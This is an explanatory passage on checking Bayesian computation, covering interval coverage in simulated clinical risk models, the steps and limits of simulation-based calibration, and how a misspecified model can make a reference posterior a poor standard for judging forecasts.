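The simulations also tested whether 95% credible intervals contained the true risk 95% of the time. For models with the wrong predictors, they replaced the true risk with the closest risk that the model could represent. The table groups the results by the number of deaths or other events per predictor in the data.

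| Prior for the coefficients | Coverage, 2.5 events | Coverage, 5 events | Coverage, 10 events | True risks below posterior median, 2.5 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 41.5% |
| Jeffreys | 95.5% | 94.7% | 95.2% | 51.8% |
| Log-F | 95.4% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 43.4% |
| Gaussian, fast approximation | 91.9% | 91.7% | 93.2% | 52.9% |
| Gaussian, full sampling | 95.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% | 46.1% |

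Coverage was close to 95% except with the fast approximation for the Gaussian prior, which gave intervals that were too narrow. The last column shows the percentage of true risks below the posterior median, which should be 50%. With the flat prior and little data it was only 41.5%, so the posteriors tended to be too low even though coverage was close to 95%.

### Simulation-based calibration

The last column comes from a looser version of *simulation-based calibration*, a test that *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced for software that computes posteriors. For complicated models, such software usually returns random draws that should follow the posterior. The test has four steps.

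1. Draw a parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data using that parameter.
3. Give the data to the software and ask for, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the parameter from step 1.

Over many repetitions, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) explains that the original parameter should look like another draw from the posterior given the simulated data. It is then one of 100 draws from the same distribution, equally likely to hold any rank among them.

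Suppose a coin's chance of heads has a flat prior from 0 to 1, and the data are a single toss. A program that mistakenly counts the toss twice will be overconfident. The true chance will be in the lowest tenth of the computed posterior about 14% of the time instead of 10%, and in the highest tenth equally often.

But a program that ignores the toss and returns draws from the prior will pass. The parameter and the draws all come from the prior, so the parameter is equally likely to fall in any position among the draws. This program resembles the forecaster who ignores the first toss, always says 0.5, and is perfectly calibrated.

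*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasises that a pass is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct posterior. It also lets the tester rank quantities that depend on the data. For example, the tester could rank each possible chance by the probability it gave to the toss that occurred. The true chance then ranks above a random draw from the prior two times in three, instead of half the time, so the program fails.

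The test can detect errors that coverage misses. In *Generative Modeling* (2025), an algorithm estimated the parameters of 2,000 simulated Ebola outbreaks. Coverage was close to the intended level and the average ranks were about right, but the full distribution of ranks was clearly uneven for three parameters and borderline for a fourth.

Checking each parameter separately can miss errors in how parameters vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which used 999 simulations to check a statistical model of language models' decisions, acknowledges this limit. The test also averages over many possible datasets. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) points out that nobody can run it for one given dataset, because that would require draws from the unknown posterior. So a hospital can learn that its software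 usually works, but not whether the posterior from its own records is right.

### Right only for the declared model

Even software that computes every posterior correctly can give bad forecasts if the prior or the rule for generating data is wrong. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* limits its claims to computation for this reason, and recommends checking the model's assumptions by comparing its predictions with data.

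The protein test avoids this problem because the declared model generated the data. Dixon's market scenarios do too, but Dixon doesn't claim that the reference model describes real markets. Suppose the five statements in the example were actually only three times as probable in a bull market as in a bear market, and Crisis remained negligible. The odds would then be 5 to 1, making the right probability for Bull 0.83. GPT-4.1-mini's recalibrated forecast of 0.805 would be closer to this than the reference posterior of 0.941, but a judge who relied on the reference would penalize the forecast.

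Discovering such an error requires real cases. Sadatsafavi and Riley could score predictions against true risks only for the patients they had invented, so for the heart-attack patients they used the record of who died.
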